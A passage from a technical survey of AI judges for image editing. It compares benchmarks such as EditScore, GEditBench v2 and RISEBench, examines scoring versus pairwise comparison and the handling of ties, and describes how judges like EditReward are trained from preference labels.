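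Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built EditScore, a judge on the same plan, by fine-tuning vision-language models on scores and reasons written by GPT-4.1. EditScore reads the instruction and both images and gives two scores from 0 to 25, one for the success of the edit and one for overediting. It uses these scores to judge prompt following (the paper's term for instruction following) and consistency. It scores naturalness and defects separately, from the edited image alone. Overall quality is again √(SC · PQ).

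Luo and colleagues tested judges on preference pairs that separate the same three qualities. Experts ranked five edits of one image three times, for prompt following, consistency and overall quality, and could put edits of similar quality in the same tier. Because they ranked each quality separately, a pretty but wrong edit can win on one without winning on all three. The rankings produced 3,072 pairs, with 944 for prompt following, 890 for consistency and 1,238 for overall quality. The group calls this test set EditReward-Bench, but another group uses that name for a different test set, so "the EditScore benchmark" is clearer.

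The separation isn't perfect. The instructions reserve the top overediting score for a "minimal edited yet effective version of original". An unchanged photograph is minimal but not effective, so one judge might give it 25 and another 0. The experts also weighed everything freely when they rated overall quality, whereas the judge's overall score comes from a fixed formula. A judge can therefore detect everything the experts saw and still disagree with them about which edit is better.

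One of the group's own examples shows how the formula behaves when the judge makes a mistake. The instruction was "Make the man handsome", and the image model smoothed his skin slightly. EditScore mistakenly found no visible difference and gave 0 for SC, so the overall score was 0 despite a PQ of 20. The example also shows how hard "the right degree" is to define, since nobody can say exactly how much handsomer the man should be.

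In the other, the user asked the model to remove a radiator and turn a black and white cat brown. The model removed the radiator but left severe orange artifacts on the cat. EditScore wrongly accepted the cat as brown and gave 22 for SC. It gave only 5 for PQ because the cats looked unnatural and blurred, so the combined score was √(22 × 5) ≈ 10.5, compared with 13.5 for a plain average. The low PQ score partly offset the mistake in SC, but only because the wrong colour also looked bad. If the cat had turned a clean, natural-looking grey, the edit might have received a high score.

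### Consistency is harder to judge than instruction following

Judges are better at telling which edit followed the instruction than which one left the rest of the image unchanged. The table shows preference accuracy on the EditScore benchmark and on EditReward-Compass, the half of *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* that tests judges.

| Benchmark | Judge | Instruction following | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
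| EditScore benchmark (2025) | GPT-5 | 77.7% | 66.9% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3% | 56.0% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 67.3% | 60.2% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.0% | 43.5% |
| EditReward-Compass (2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2% | 60.0% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.4% | 59.8% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 74.7% | 48.5% |

On the EditScore benchmark, a judge has to give the preferred image a strictly higher score, so a tie counts as an error. Qwen2.5-VL-72B can therefore fall below 50% without systematically preferring the worse image. Ties may also explain part of the gap, if judges tend to give similar edits the same overediting score.

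Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine-grained comparison that consistency requires. A judge can use the instruction to locate the requested change, but it has to search the whole picture for unwanted ones, such as a new pattern in the curtains or a slightly different face in the background. In 2023, Ku and colleagues found that judges at the time sometimes rated an image with a small edit as identical to its source.

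People have the same trouble when they work alone. When single experts ranked the same edits independently, they agreed completely on prompt following 90.29% of the time but on consistency only 82.88%. Luo and colleagues then had the experts work in pairs and discuss what they saw. The pairs agreed with other pairs 93.33% of the time on prompt following and 95.00% on consistency. Single experts probably disagreed more about consistency because each missed unwanted changes that a second person would have noticed. Differences in taste are a less likely explanation, because discussion within each pair shouldn't have brought separate pairs so close together.

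The results on EditReward-Compass support this. The benchmark includes a pair only if all five annotators who checked it agreed, so doubtful labels are unlikely to explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro is 23 points worse on consistency. However, in many pairs both images come from the same editing model, as they would in reinforcement learning, and such images probably differ less than images from two different models.

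Training can reduce the gap between a judge's accuracy on instruction following and on consistency. On EditReward-Compass, the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B scored 56.5% on instruction following and 25.4% on consistency. The version of EditScore fine-tuned from that model scored about the same on instruction following (57.4%) and about twice as high on consistency (52.2%), though the consistency score is still close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

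### A benchmark and a judge for consistency

*GEditBench v2*, from March 2026, addresses consistency directly. Most of its 1,200 test cases belong to 22 defined tasks, such as removing an object, changing its material, translating text in an image, converting a chart and moving the camera. Another 100 form an open-set category of popular requests from the web that fit none of these tasks. The benchmark excludes edits that combine several source images because open vision-language models are still much worse than proprietary ones at comparing many images.

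GPT-4o compares pairs of results for instruction following and visual quality. To judge consistency, Jiang and colleagues trained their own model, PVC-Judge, which takes the source image and two edits and picks the edit that better preserved what the instruction didn't target. Training it required many preference pairs, most of which they built without human labels by measuring the edited and unedited parts of each image separately.

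For the cup, a language model would extract the target, "the second cup from the left", from the instruction. A vision-language model would then find it in the source image, and that area would become the edit region. (The vision-language model looks for an added object in the result, and for a replaced or recoloured one in both images.) Everything outside the edit region should match the source, and three similarity measures test whether it does.

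Inside the edit region, the measure depends on the task. If the user asked for a new colour, the program compares only lightness, so it penalizes a lost fold in the cloth but not the new hue. For a new material, it compares estimated depth, which should stay the same when a wooden chair becomes a metal one. For people, it checks face, hair and body separately and skips whichever of these the user wanted to change.

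Seven editing models produced results for each instruction. Results in the top 30% on the main measures could be winners, and those in the bottom 30% could be losers. The program kept a pair only if the winner was better in one region and no worse in the other, and a majority of the remaining measures agreed. The group fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on these pairs and on pairs of whole-scene edits labelled by Gemini 3 Pro, about 128,000 pairs in total.

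This method has the same weakness as the masked pixel comparison. When an image model removes a cup, the edit region is the cup. Unless that region also includes the cup's shadow, a result that correctly removes the shadow differs more from the source and may lose to one that leaves it. PVC-Judge has a similar problem because its instructions are to check regions "outside the explicit scope of the editing instruction", which, read literally, include the shadow.

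To test the judge, Jiang and colleagues built VCReward-Bench, which has 3,506 pairs labelled by experts across 21 tasks. PVC-Judge picked the experts' choice 81.82% of the time, compared with 76.89% for GPT-5.1 and 73.07% for the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B. Gemini 3 Pro beat all three, with 87.13%. PVC-Judge's result is impressive for a small open model, but it varies a good deal between tasks. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 20 points for colour changes, where the region measures fit the task well, but by only 5 points for removals, to 74.19%. Leftover shadows may be part of the reason, but they can't be all of it, because accuracy on added objects, which should cast new shadows, rose by 14 points.

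VCReward-Bench also separates consistency from other qualities more strictly than ordinary use does. A pair qualifies only if the more consistent image is at least as good overall and in both instruction following and visual quality. An image returned unchanged would therefore almost never win, and a judge can do well on the benchmark without weighing consistency against a failed edit.

That problem reappears when the judge ranks editing models. The table shows Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. A model with a 100-point lead over another would be expected to win about 64% of their comparisons. The ratings in the last column come from people's votes on different images in a public arena.

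| Editing model | Instruction following | Visual quality | Consistency | Overall | Human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 1,126 | 1,066 | 1,108 | 1,096 | 1,251 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1,260 | 1,149 | 846 | 1,071 | 1,270 |
| GLM-Image | 787 | 1,023 | 1,109 | 979 | 930 |
| Bagel | 820 | 694 | 987 | 851 | 915 |

GLM-Image has the highest average consistency rating of the 16 models tested and the lowest average rating for instruction following. Jiang and colleagues call this the "under-editing" trap, because the model preserves the image by barely editing it.

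GPT Image 1.5 has the opposite profile. It follows instructions best and has the second-lowest consistency rating, yet it comes first in the human vote. Perhaps voters care more about getting the change they asked for than about the rest of the picture. They may also fail to notice what else has changed, as single annotators often do. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, but the answer affects how much weight a developer should give consistency. People who miss an unwanted change in a quick comparison may still mind it later, for example in a family photograph.

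### Edits that require inference

Some instructions don't describe the result. "Show this banana after two weeks" requires knowledge that bananas turn brown, both to make the edit and to judge it. RISEBench, a benchmark introduced in *Envisioning Beyond the Pixels* (2025), covers four kinds of edit like this. Temporal edits show how something develops by itself over time, and causal edits show the effect of an outside force or event. Spatial edits require an understanding of how objects are arranged. Logical edits require applying rules to what is in the image, as in solving a puzzle.

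*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to 1,000 cases in October 2026. It added counterfactual edits, which show something that couldn't happen, and hybrid edits, which combine several kinds of reasoning over successive instructions. The best of 58 editing systems, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, reached only 56.6% accuracy. Recent models mostly kept the source's appearance and produced plausible pictures, but often got the answer wrong, especially on logical and hybrid edits. KRIS-Bench, an earlier benchmark that Yang and colleagues describe, sorts its 1,267 cases by whether they require factual, conceptual or procedural knowledge.

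In these cases a judge has to solve the problem itself before it can check the edit, and if it makes the same mistake as the image model, it will approve a wrong answer. Edit-Compass addresses this by giving the judge the expected result for reasoning tasks. For puzzles such as finding the best path through a grid, a program draws the source image and calculates the solution, so the judge only has to check whether the edited image shows it. This works for a benchmark with prepared answers, but a user who uploads a new puzzle doesn't supply the solution.

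Under-editing also looks especially good on reasoning edits. On the Edit-Compass puzzles with Chinese instructions, FLUX.1 Kontext Dev scored 1.01 for carrying out the instruction, and no model scored below 1. Yet it scored 4.43 for consistency and 4.85 for visual quality, both higher than Nano Banana Pro, which solved many of the puzzles. FLUX.1 Kontext Dev probably returned most images nearly untouched, because it follows Chinese instructions much less well than English ones. Its three scores have a plain average of 3.43, compared with 2.98 for Seedream 4.5, which scored 1.48, 2.89 and 4.58. The VIEScore rule reverses the order, giving about 2.2 for FLUX.1 Kontext Dev and 2.6 for Seedream 4.5.

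The margin is small because the lowest possible score is 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, an unedited image with perfect picture quality still gets √(1 × 5) ≈ 2.2. The VIEScore rule gives complete failure an overall score of zero only if the judge's scale includes zero.

Counterfactual edits create another conflict between the conditions. If a user asks for a waterfall that flows upwards, a correct result is physically impossible, and a judge that marks down impossible scenes will penalize the image model for following the instruction. "Looks sound" therefore has to mean that the picture is coherent and free of defects, not that the scene is physically possible. Hybrid edits make preservation harder to judge. After three instructions in a row, the original no longer shows what should stay the same, so the judge has to compare the picture with what the earlier steps should have produced.

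### Edits that leave no region unchanged

If a user asks to restyle a photograph as a watercolour, almost every pixel should change, including the background. The edit is still inconsistent if, for example, a house gains a window or a woman becomes a different person. For such edits, consistency means preserving particular properties of the scene, which vary by task. The table gives each judge's accuracy on VCReward-Bench for five of these tasks and briefly describes what each edit should preserve.

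| Task | What should stay the same | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | PVC-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style transfer | Objects and layout | 84.1% | 82.9% | 84.2% |
| Change of light, season or weather | Objects and layout | 86.6% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Camera movement | The scene, from a new viewpoint | 88.3% | 82.5% | 79.7% |
| New scene with the same person | The person's identity | 81.0% | 65.7% | 80.2% |
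| Line drawing to full image | The shapes in the drawing | 76.3% | 68.9% | 66.1% |

An edit that changes the whole picture isn't necessarily harder to judge than one that leaves part of it unchanged. GPT-5.1 is right 82.9% of the time on style transfer but only 68.5% on object removal, where nearly the whole picture should stay the same. This is possibly because style transfers tend to go wrong in large ways, such as moving or dropping an object, whereas a removal may spoil only the texture of a tabletop. Line drawings are difficult for all three judges. A sketch fixes a few outlines but leaves colour, material and lighting open, so a judge has little to check the result against.

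For changes of style and light, Jiang and colleagues could not divide the image into regions, so they had Gemini 3 Pro choose the winner in each training pair. PVC-Judge's accuracy was within half a point of Gemini's on both. Further improvement might require human labels or better measures, since a judge trained this way also learns Gemini's mistakes.

A single edit can require changes to many parts of an image. When an edit changes the season, Pu and colleagues expect the light, shadows, vegetation and ground to change together. If a user turns a summer garden into a winter one, the leaves should go but the trees should stay. A rule about which regions may change can't make this distinction, because the leaves and the trees are in the same place. Judging the edit requires knowledge of which features of a garden depend on the season.

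Sometimes even the requested change has no clear limits. One open-set prompt in GEditBench v2 is to make a picture book look as if a five-year-old had drawn it. A convincing result would get the proportions wrong, which would be a consistency failure in an ordinary style transfer. Another prompt is to mark in red pen where the user could improve, and the right marks depend on what the picture is and what counts as better. VCReward-Bench covers only defined tasks, so its results don't show how well judges handle requests like these.

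## Should a judge score one image at a time or compare two?

A judge that scores images one at a time has to apply the same scale in every call. If one edit gets a 7 and another gets a 6 in a separate call, the first may be better, or the judge may have scored it more leniently. A judge that receives both edits in one call only has to decide which is better, and any leniency applies to both.

Suppose one edit deserves 7.0 and another 6.5, and the judge's leniency varies between calls with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two separate scores has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41 points, so the worse edit scores higher about 36% of the time. In a single comparison, the leniency cancels out. Comparison can't help a judge that fails to see the relevant difference, though, because mistakes about what is in the images remain.

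Jiang and colleagues add that a scoring judge may stop telling good edits apart as image models improve, because it learns its scores from a fixed set of training images and tends to give similar scores to edits unlike any of them. In their tests of four vision-language models, comparisons agreed with people more often than scores did on instruction following, visual quality and consistency.

### Switching the same model from scores to comparisons

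In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested both formats on existing vision-language models without further training. When comparing two images, the judge could not declare a tie. The table shows preference accuracy in percent. The last two rows are for a version of UnifiedReward fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL 8B.

| Judge | GenAI-Bench, image generation | GenAI-Bench, editing | EditScore benchmark |
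|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, scoring | 49.1 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, comparing | 60.5 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| GLM 4.6V Flash, scoring | 48.2 | 73.2 | 68.3 |
| GLM 4.6V Flash, comparing | 54.7 | 81.3 | 87.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B, scoring | 50.7 | 66.4 | 53.4 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B, comparing | 61.9 | 83.1 | 75.0 |
| UnifiedReward, scoring | 64.2 | 81.5 | 75.0 |
| UnifiedReward, comparing | 67.0 | 82.5 | 73.3 |

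All three untuned models did better on all three tests when they compared two images instead of scoring one at a time, with gains of 6.5 to 25.4 points. On the EditScore benchmark, two of these small open models moved ahead of GPT-5, which gets 75.5% by scoring. The methods differ, however, because the paper's table has no result for GPT-5 comparing two images.

The two formats also used different prompts. The scores on the EditScore benchmark came from that benchmark's protocol, which combines separate scores by a fixed formula. The comparison prompt required step-by-step reasoning on four criteria, then an overall verdict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the prompt, or from letting the judge weigh the criteria freely.

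Comparisons were also more repeatable. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL 8B five times on the same pairs and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the runs always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. Alpha was 0.73 for single-image scoring and 0.86 for comparison on GenAI-Bench, and 0.58 and 0.71 on the EditScore benchmark. To make the formats comparable, they converted each pair of scores into "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". A change from a tie to a narrow lead then counts as much as a complete reversal, so near-ties may explain part of the difference.

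### How Elo ratings turn comparisons into a ranking

A researcher who wants to rank image models needs to combine thousands of separate verdicts. Elo ratings, which come from chess, do this by giving each model a rating R such that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. If model A wins 65 of 100 comparisons with model B, A's lead is 400 · log₁₀(65/35) ≈ 108 points.

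With more than two models, the results rarely fit together exactly. Suppose B also wins 65 of 100 comparisons with model C. A should then lead C by about 215 points and win about 77 of 100 comparisons, but suppose it wins only 70. The program finds the ratings that make all the observed results together most probable. Here it puts A about 86 points above B and 172 above C. These ratings predict slightly fewer wins than observed for A over B and for B over C, and more than observed for A over C.

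Li and colleagues collected 6,086 editing prompts, including 2,511 that combine several source images. Their judge compares each pair of results in both orders, and if it picks different winners, each model gets half a win. They fit all the ratings at once. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that the traditional chess method instead updates ratings after every game, so the result depends on the order of the games.

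The ratings were checked against people's preferences on LMArena, a public website where users vote between the outputs of two anonymous models. On a shared set of editing prompts, Elo ratings from Qwen3-VL 8B had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the LMArena ranking, compared with only 0.36 for average scores from GPT-4.1.

This correlation is much weaker evidence for comparison than the accuracy figures are. It covers only seven image models, so a rough 95% interval around 0.36 runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. The judges were also different, and most of the GPT-4.1 scores came from other groups' papers. The highest average score, Qwen-Image-Edit's, came from its own developers' report. Noise in individual scores is also unlikely to explain the low correlation, because it should mostly average out over hundreds of prompts.

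Li and colleagues used a larger judge, Qwen3-VL 32B, on their full set of prompts. The correlation with LMArena was 0.87 for basic edits, 0.80 for edits that require reasoning and 0.50 for edits with several source images. They attribute the 0.50 correlation to LMArena's simpler prompts, which is plausible because the judge was only about 2 points less accurate on pairs with several source images than on basic edits. Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.929 between their overall Elo ratings and a different public arena, across 16 editing models. This supports ranking by comparison, though they did not also rank the same models by scoring images one at a time.

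A judge can rank models well even if many of its verdicts are wrong. The 32B judge agreed with people on 68.0% of the pairs used to test it. If one image model is better on 65% of prompts and the judge errs at random on 32% of them, the better model wins 0.65 × 0.68 + 0.35 × 0.32 ≈ 55% of the comparisons. Its Elo lead shrinks from 108 points to about 38, but over 1,948 prompts a 55% win rate is very unlikely to be luck. Averaging over prompts doesn't remove errors that consistently favour one model, such as a preference for its style. It also doesn't help with best-of-N selection, where a single wrong verdict can give the user the wrong image.

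Comparison may also make a ranking depend less on which judge produced it. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine language models score the answers of 42 text systems from 0 to 5. With one judge and an unlimited number of test questions, the reliability of the scores can rise no higher than

V_s / (V_s + V_sj),

where V_s is the variance due to real differences between systems and V_sj is the variance due to judges disagreeing about particular systems. More questions don't reduce V_sj. On four sets of questions, this ceiling was between 0.600 and 0.792. At 0.600, there are two units of disagreement between judges for every three of real difference. For comparisons, the ceiling was 0.986. The gap is narrower with current judges, since the six newest had ceilings of 0.798 to 0.929 when scoring. Nobody seems to have made the same measurement for images.

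### How ties affect accuracy

Qwen3-VL 8B scored edits in the EditScore benchmark from 0 to 10. It gave the edit that experts preferred a higher score in 58.3% of pairs, the same score in 23.5% and a lower score in 18.2%. The benchmark counts tied scores as errors, so the model's accuracy is 58.3%. Luo and colleagues left out pairs that the experts had tied.

*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL 8B gets only 23.9% for consistency on this benchmark. If the judge was right on at least half of the pairs where it picked a winner, it must have tied more than half of all pairs. Reversing its verdicts would therefore gain little, since the ties would remain.

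Other papers drop ties or give them half credit. The next table applies all three rules to the same verdicts. TRM is a scoring judge that Bai and colleagues fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-9B. The whole numbers are calculated from the reported figures.

| Scoring judge and test | Tied pairs | Ties dropped | Half credit | Ties as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, EditScore benchmark | 23.5% | 76% | 70% | 58.3% |
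| Qwen3.5-9B, text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 56.6% | 59.4% | 53.5% | 25% |
| TRM, same pairs | 20.7% | 67.9% | 63.9% | 54% |

Dropping ties inflates the accuracy of a judge that ties on most pairs, because it may separate only the easy ones. Giving ties half credit is the fairest rule for best-of-2 selection, where a developer would break a tie at random and be right half the time. Counting ties as errors is harsh for that purpose, but it reveals when a judge ties too often to provide a useful training signal for reinforcement learning.

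### How much of the gain comes from forcing a choice?

Li and colleagues found a gain of about 25 points for Qwen3-VL 8B on the EditScore benchmark. With half credit for ties, it falls to about 14 points, from 70% to 83.7%, so nearly half of the reported gain comes from how the benchmark treats ties.

Better handling of ties can't explain the whole gain. If comparison had resolved every tied pair correctly and changed nothing else, accuracy would have been 58.3 + 23.5 = 81.8%. The actual figure is higher, so comparison must also have corrected some pairs that the scores had put in the wrong order.

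A further experiment let Qwen3-VL 8B declare ties when comparing images. On GenAI-Bench pairs where people had a clear preference, it called a tie almost 40% of the time, and its accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 83.9% without the tie option. If its other verdicts stayed the same, it picked the right image in about three quarters of the pairs it had previously called ties, so it could usually detect a difference that it didn't report when ties were allowed.

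The 83.9% matches the editing column of the earlier table, which suggests these are the same pairs. If so, comparing with a tie option was less accurate than scoring, at 73.4%. Most of the benefit on this test then depended on both showing two images and requiring a winner.

Evidence from text judges points the same way. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two. When GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, so 59.8% of pairs tied. When it compared them, it declared a tie in only 3.9% of pairs, although the prompt allowed ties. Accuracy with half credit for ties was 60.5% for scoring and 80.6% for comparison. Excluding each format's ties, accuracy rose only from 75.2% to 81.1%, so most of the gain came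 from having fewer ties. In pairs where the scores had tied but the reference labels had not, the comparisons were right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 evidently didn't need to be forced to choose, so removing the tie option may matter more for small models.

Some methods reduce ties without comparing images. Luo and colleagues widened the scale from 0–10 to 0–25, which raised the accuracy of their 7B judge from 60.5% to 65.9%. With a 0–30 scale, accuracy was only 62.9%. Averaging four scores for each image raised it to 72.7%. The researchers attribute this gain to the different reasoning in each pass, but averages also tie less often because they can take many more values than single scores.

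Recalibration can correct a judge that is consistently too generous, but it won't help here because it can't separate two images with the same score or reverse a wrong order. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* studies language models that review academic papers, and attributes the advantage of comparison to where the scores fall on the scale. That advantage disappeared once the scores were recalibrated, so the scores had apparently ordered the papers about as well as the comparisons did.

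### When comparison helps less

UnifiedReward was already trained to produce both ratings and comparisons. Switching it from scoring to comparing lowered its accuracy on the EditScore benchmark from 75.0% to 73.3%, while the untuned model it was built from gained 25.4 points. On GenAI-Bench, the switch improved UnifiedReward's results by 2.8 points on image generation and 1.0 on editing. Training on ratings seems to teach a model to use a scale consistently, so it benefits less from comparing. Still, the untuned model was more accurate at comparing (83.7%) than UnifiedReward was in either format.

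Comparing two images doesn't make every untuned model a reliable judge. Bai and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B was right only 51.4% of the time when it compared the editing pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, and it often changed its answer when the two images were swapped.

A forced choice can also let a small bias decide the result. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested text judges with "distractor" features, which appeal to the judge but don't make an answer better. These features flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and only 9% of absolute scores, possibly because a slight preference can decide between two nearly equal answers but is too small to change a score on a coarse scale. The same could happen with images if, for example, a judge favours saturated colours. A lack of evidence to separate the images would then explain both why some judges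 tie too often and why others are too easily swayed.

### The case for scoring

As the number of images grows, the number of calls grows much faster for comparisons than for scores. The table includes the case of 24 images per prompt because Bai and colleagues generated that many when they trained the image model BAGEL.

| Method | Calls for N images | 8 images | 24 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each image once | N | 8 | 24 |
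| Compare every pair once | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 276 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | N(N − 1) | 56 | 552 |

Scoring eight images four times each takes 32 calls, about as many as the 28 needed to compare every pair once. With 24 images, scoring takes 96 calls and comparing every pair takes 276. The judge also has to process one more image in each comparison than when it scores a single image.

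The number of pairwise comparisons is manageable for a leaderboard. Jiang and colleagues point out that the full set is needed only once. After that, each new model has to be compared with every existing model, but the existing models don't have to be compared with each other again. Reinforcement learning can't reuse earlier comparisons this way, because every training step produces new images.

Knockout tournaments and sorting take fewer comparisons than judging every pair. With eight images, a tournament finds a winner in seven comparisons, and a standard sorting method ranks them all in at most 17. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes earlier work that used sorting for text. Both methods skip comparisons by assuming that the verdicts are consistent, so one mistake can eliminate the best image. Comparing each image with a single reference takes about as many calls as scoring, but the reward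 then depends on the reference, and every candidate may beat a poor one.

In best-of-N selection, the extra calls needed to compare answers may not be worthwhile. In an exploratory analysis by Landesberg of sets of four text answers, combining the available comparisons captured 51.3% of the improvement that perfect selection would give over a random choice, while scores captured 20.7%. But in a stricter test that compared every pair and accounted for the tokens used, comparison did worse than scoring with both GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

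A score can also show that both images fail. Suppose a user asks for a cup to be removed and two results still contain it. A comparison has to pick one of them, perhaps for its sharper tabletop, and the developer cannot tell from that choice that neither is usable. If both scored low, the developer would know to generate more images or leave the pair out of a training set. In GRPO, equal scores produce no update, which is reasonable if every image has failed in the same way. Forced choices would still produce winners, and training would push the image model towards whatever distinguished them from the losers.

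A judge's comparisons can also form cycles, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which can't happen when each image is scored separately. Elo ratings hide these cycles. If each of three models beats the next in 70% of comparisons around the cycle, all three get the same rating. Ranking models by their win rate against one fixed baseline is more common and can also mislead. With C as the baseline, B would rank above A even though A beats B directly. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looked for such cycles among text judges and recommends tournaments between all the models instead of a single baseline.

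### Comparing in training and scoring in use

A judge can learn from comparisons and still score one image at a time. In *RationalRewards* (2026), a larger teacher model first compares two images and explains its preference. It then scores each image separately from 1 to 4, with the explanation as a hint, and the prompt encourages fractional scores. The scores can thus reflect differences that the teacher detected only by comparing the images.

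Bai and colleagues argue that a judge should learn by comparing images but score them one at a time when it is used to train an image model. They are concerned that pairwise judging takes more calls, and that a judge whose verdict changes with the order of the images would give the image model contradictory rewards. Pref-GRPO, a method for training image models, uses comparisons instead and rewards each image by its win rate within the group.

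Training for TRM started with a model that had learned from about 48,000 scored examples, then used about 4,000 preference pairs to improve its ability to tell similar images apart. The obvious reward for these pairs, the Bradley-Terry probability of the correct choice, keeps rising as the gap between the two scores widens, even when the order is already right. In the TRM experiments, scores for preferred images drifted towards the top of the scale and scores for the others towards the bottom. The resulting judge can separate good images from bad ones but can't distinguish the levels of quality in between.

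Their alternative, Pairwise Dual-Group Relative Policy Optimization (PD-GRPO), stops rewarding the gap once it is wide enough. The judge writes eight evaluations of each image without seeing the other. An evaluation of the preferred image earns a reward of 1 if

its score − average score of the other image > m,

and 0 otherwise. The rule for the other image is the mirror image of this. The margin m is 0 for edits and 0.05 for text-to-image results, on scores rescaled to a common range. Suppose the worse image has an average score of 0.60 and m is 0.05. Scores of 0.70 and 0.95 for the preferred image both earn 1, so there is no incentive to exaggerate, while a score of 0.62 earns nothing.

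This step raised accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 from 65.8% to 67.9% for text-to-image pairs, with ties dropped, and from 53.0% to 58.2% for edits. On the same edits, the untuned Qwen3-VL 8B averaged 62.0% by comparing two images at a time. Ties probably account for some of that difference, but scoring one image at a time still appears to be somewhat less accurate, though its rewards take less compute and don't depend on which images the judge sees together.

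## How are judges trained from preference labels?

To train a judge, developers collect source images and instructions, run several image models on them, and have people or another model label the results. They then discard the labels they trust least and fine-tune a vision-language model on the rest. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used trained annotators to label the edits, while *EditScore* (Luo and colleagues) used GPT-4.1. The two projects also differ in nearly all the other steps.

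| Step | EditReward | EditScore |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 9,557, mostly from public benchmarks | New ones, written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| Edits per instruction | 12 from six models, 7 of them labelled | 5 from five models |
| Labeller | One trained annotator per image | GPT-4.1 |
| Training set | About 200,000 pairs | 70,000 samples |
| What the judge outputs | Two numbers | Reasons, then a score |

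### Instructions and candidate edits

More than half of EditReward's instructions (5,611) come from the Emu Edit dataset, and most of the others come from four other public benchmarks. People had already checked these instructions, so few of them should be impossible to carry out. However, those benchmarks are no longer independent tests of anything built with the judge.

Luo and colleagues had a model write new instructions for a varied set of photographs, with existing instructions as examples. Models tend to repeat themselves, so the group then picked 1,000 instructions for each editing task using K-center greedy, a method that repeatedly adds the instruction least like those already chosen.

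Both groups used several editing models because a judge trained on one model's output would mostly learn that model's faults. Wu and colleagues also varied the random seed, which gave them 12 edits per instruction, and showed annotators seven of these, chosen at random.

### What EditReward's annotators recorded

Annotators scored each edit from 1 to 4 on visual quality and on instruction following. Visual quality covers physical plausibility, visible defects and overall appeal. Instruction following covers whether the edit is the one requested, is complete and leaves everything else unchanged. A 4 means a flawless edit, a 3 a small omission, a 2 a partial edit or noticeable changes elsewhere, and a 1 complete failure.

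Instruction following and consistency therefore share one score. An edit that turns the car blue but alters the street can get a 2, and so can one that leaves the street alone but colours only half the car. This may help explain why Wu and colleagues found that the finished judge sometimes gives high scores to edits with badly altered backgrounds, including one that got 3.5 out of 4.

The group trained the annotators, calibrated them against each other and spot-checked their work, but only one person scored each training image. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68 for instruction following and 0.57 for visual quality. Krippendorff recommends relying on labels with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. A different annotator would probably have scored many of the training images differently. In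 the group's benchmark, three people scored every edit and the majority decided, but only the loss function limits the effect of disagreement in the training data.

### EditReward's loss function

Seven scored edits make 21 possible pairs, so 9,557 instructions can yield about 200,000. EditReward learns from these pairs as a scalar judge, without writing any text. Two added scoring layers, one for each quality, each output a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which represents the judge's uncertainty. Wu and colleagues average the two means to get one score per image, and then use a formula from Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*:

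P(A preferred to B) = average of σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A ~ N(μ_A, s_A²) and r_B ~ N(μ_B, s_B²)

loss = −log P(preferred image wins).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with uncertain rewards. Suppose edit A has mean scores of 1.6 and 0.8, which average 1.2, and edit B has mean scores of 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4. With no uncertainty, the probability that A wins is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69. It falls to about 0.64 if each overall score has a standard deviation of 1, and to about 0.60 if the standard deviation is 2. If the annotator chose B, a standard deviation of 1 also reduces the penalty from 1.17 to about 1.03. The judge can therefore give probabilities closer to 0.5 for pairs that people label inconsistently, and a single odd label changes it less.

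The benefit seems modest. When Ma and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with this one, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 76.9% on their own test set and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's.

Ties get special treatment. Suppose A scores 4 for instruction following and 2 for visual quality, while B scores 3 for both. The totals are equal, but each edit is better in one respect. Wu and colleagues put such a pair into the training data twice, once with A as the winner and once with B, and argue that this teaches the judge about trade-offs. However, the combined penalty is

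−log P − log(1 − P),

which is lowest at P = 0.5. The two copies therefore push the average scores together, and because the loss uses only those averages, it doesn't tell the judge that A followed the instruction better.

*R²LR* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative on edits guided by a reference image. It kept a similar loss for overall preferences and added a penalty for scoring two edits differently on any individual quality where their labels tie. With the same labels, accuracy on pairs that people had scored differently rose from 75.1% to 77.2%.

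### What the training achieved

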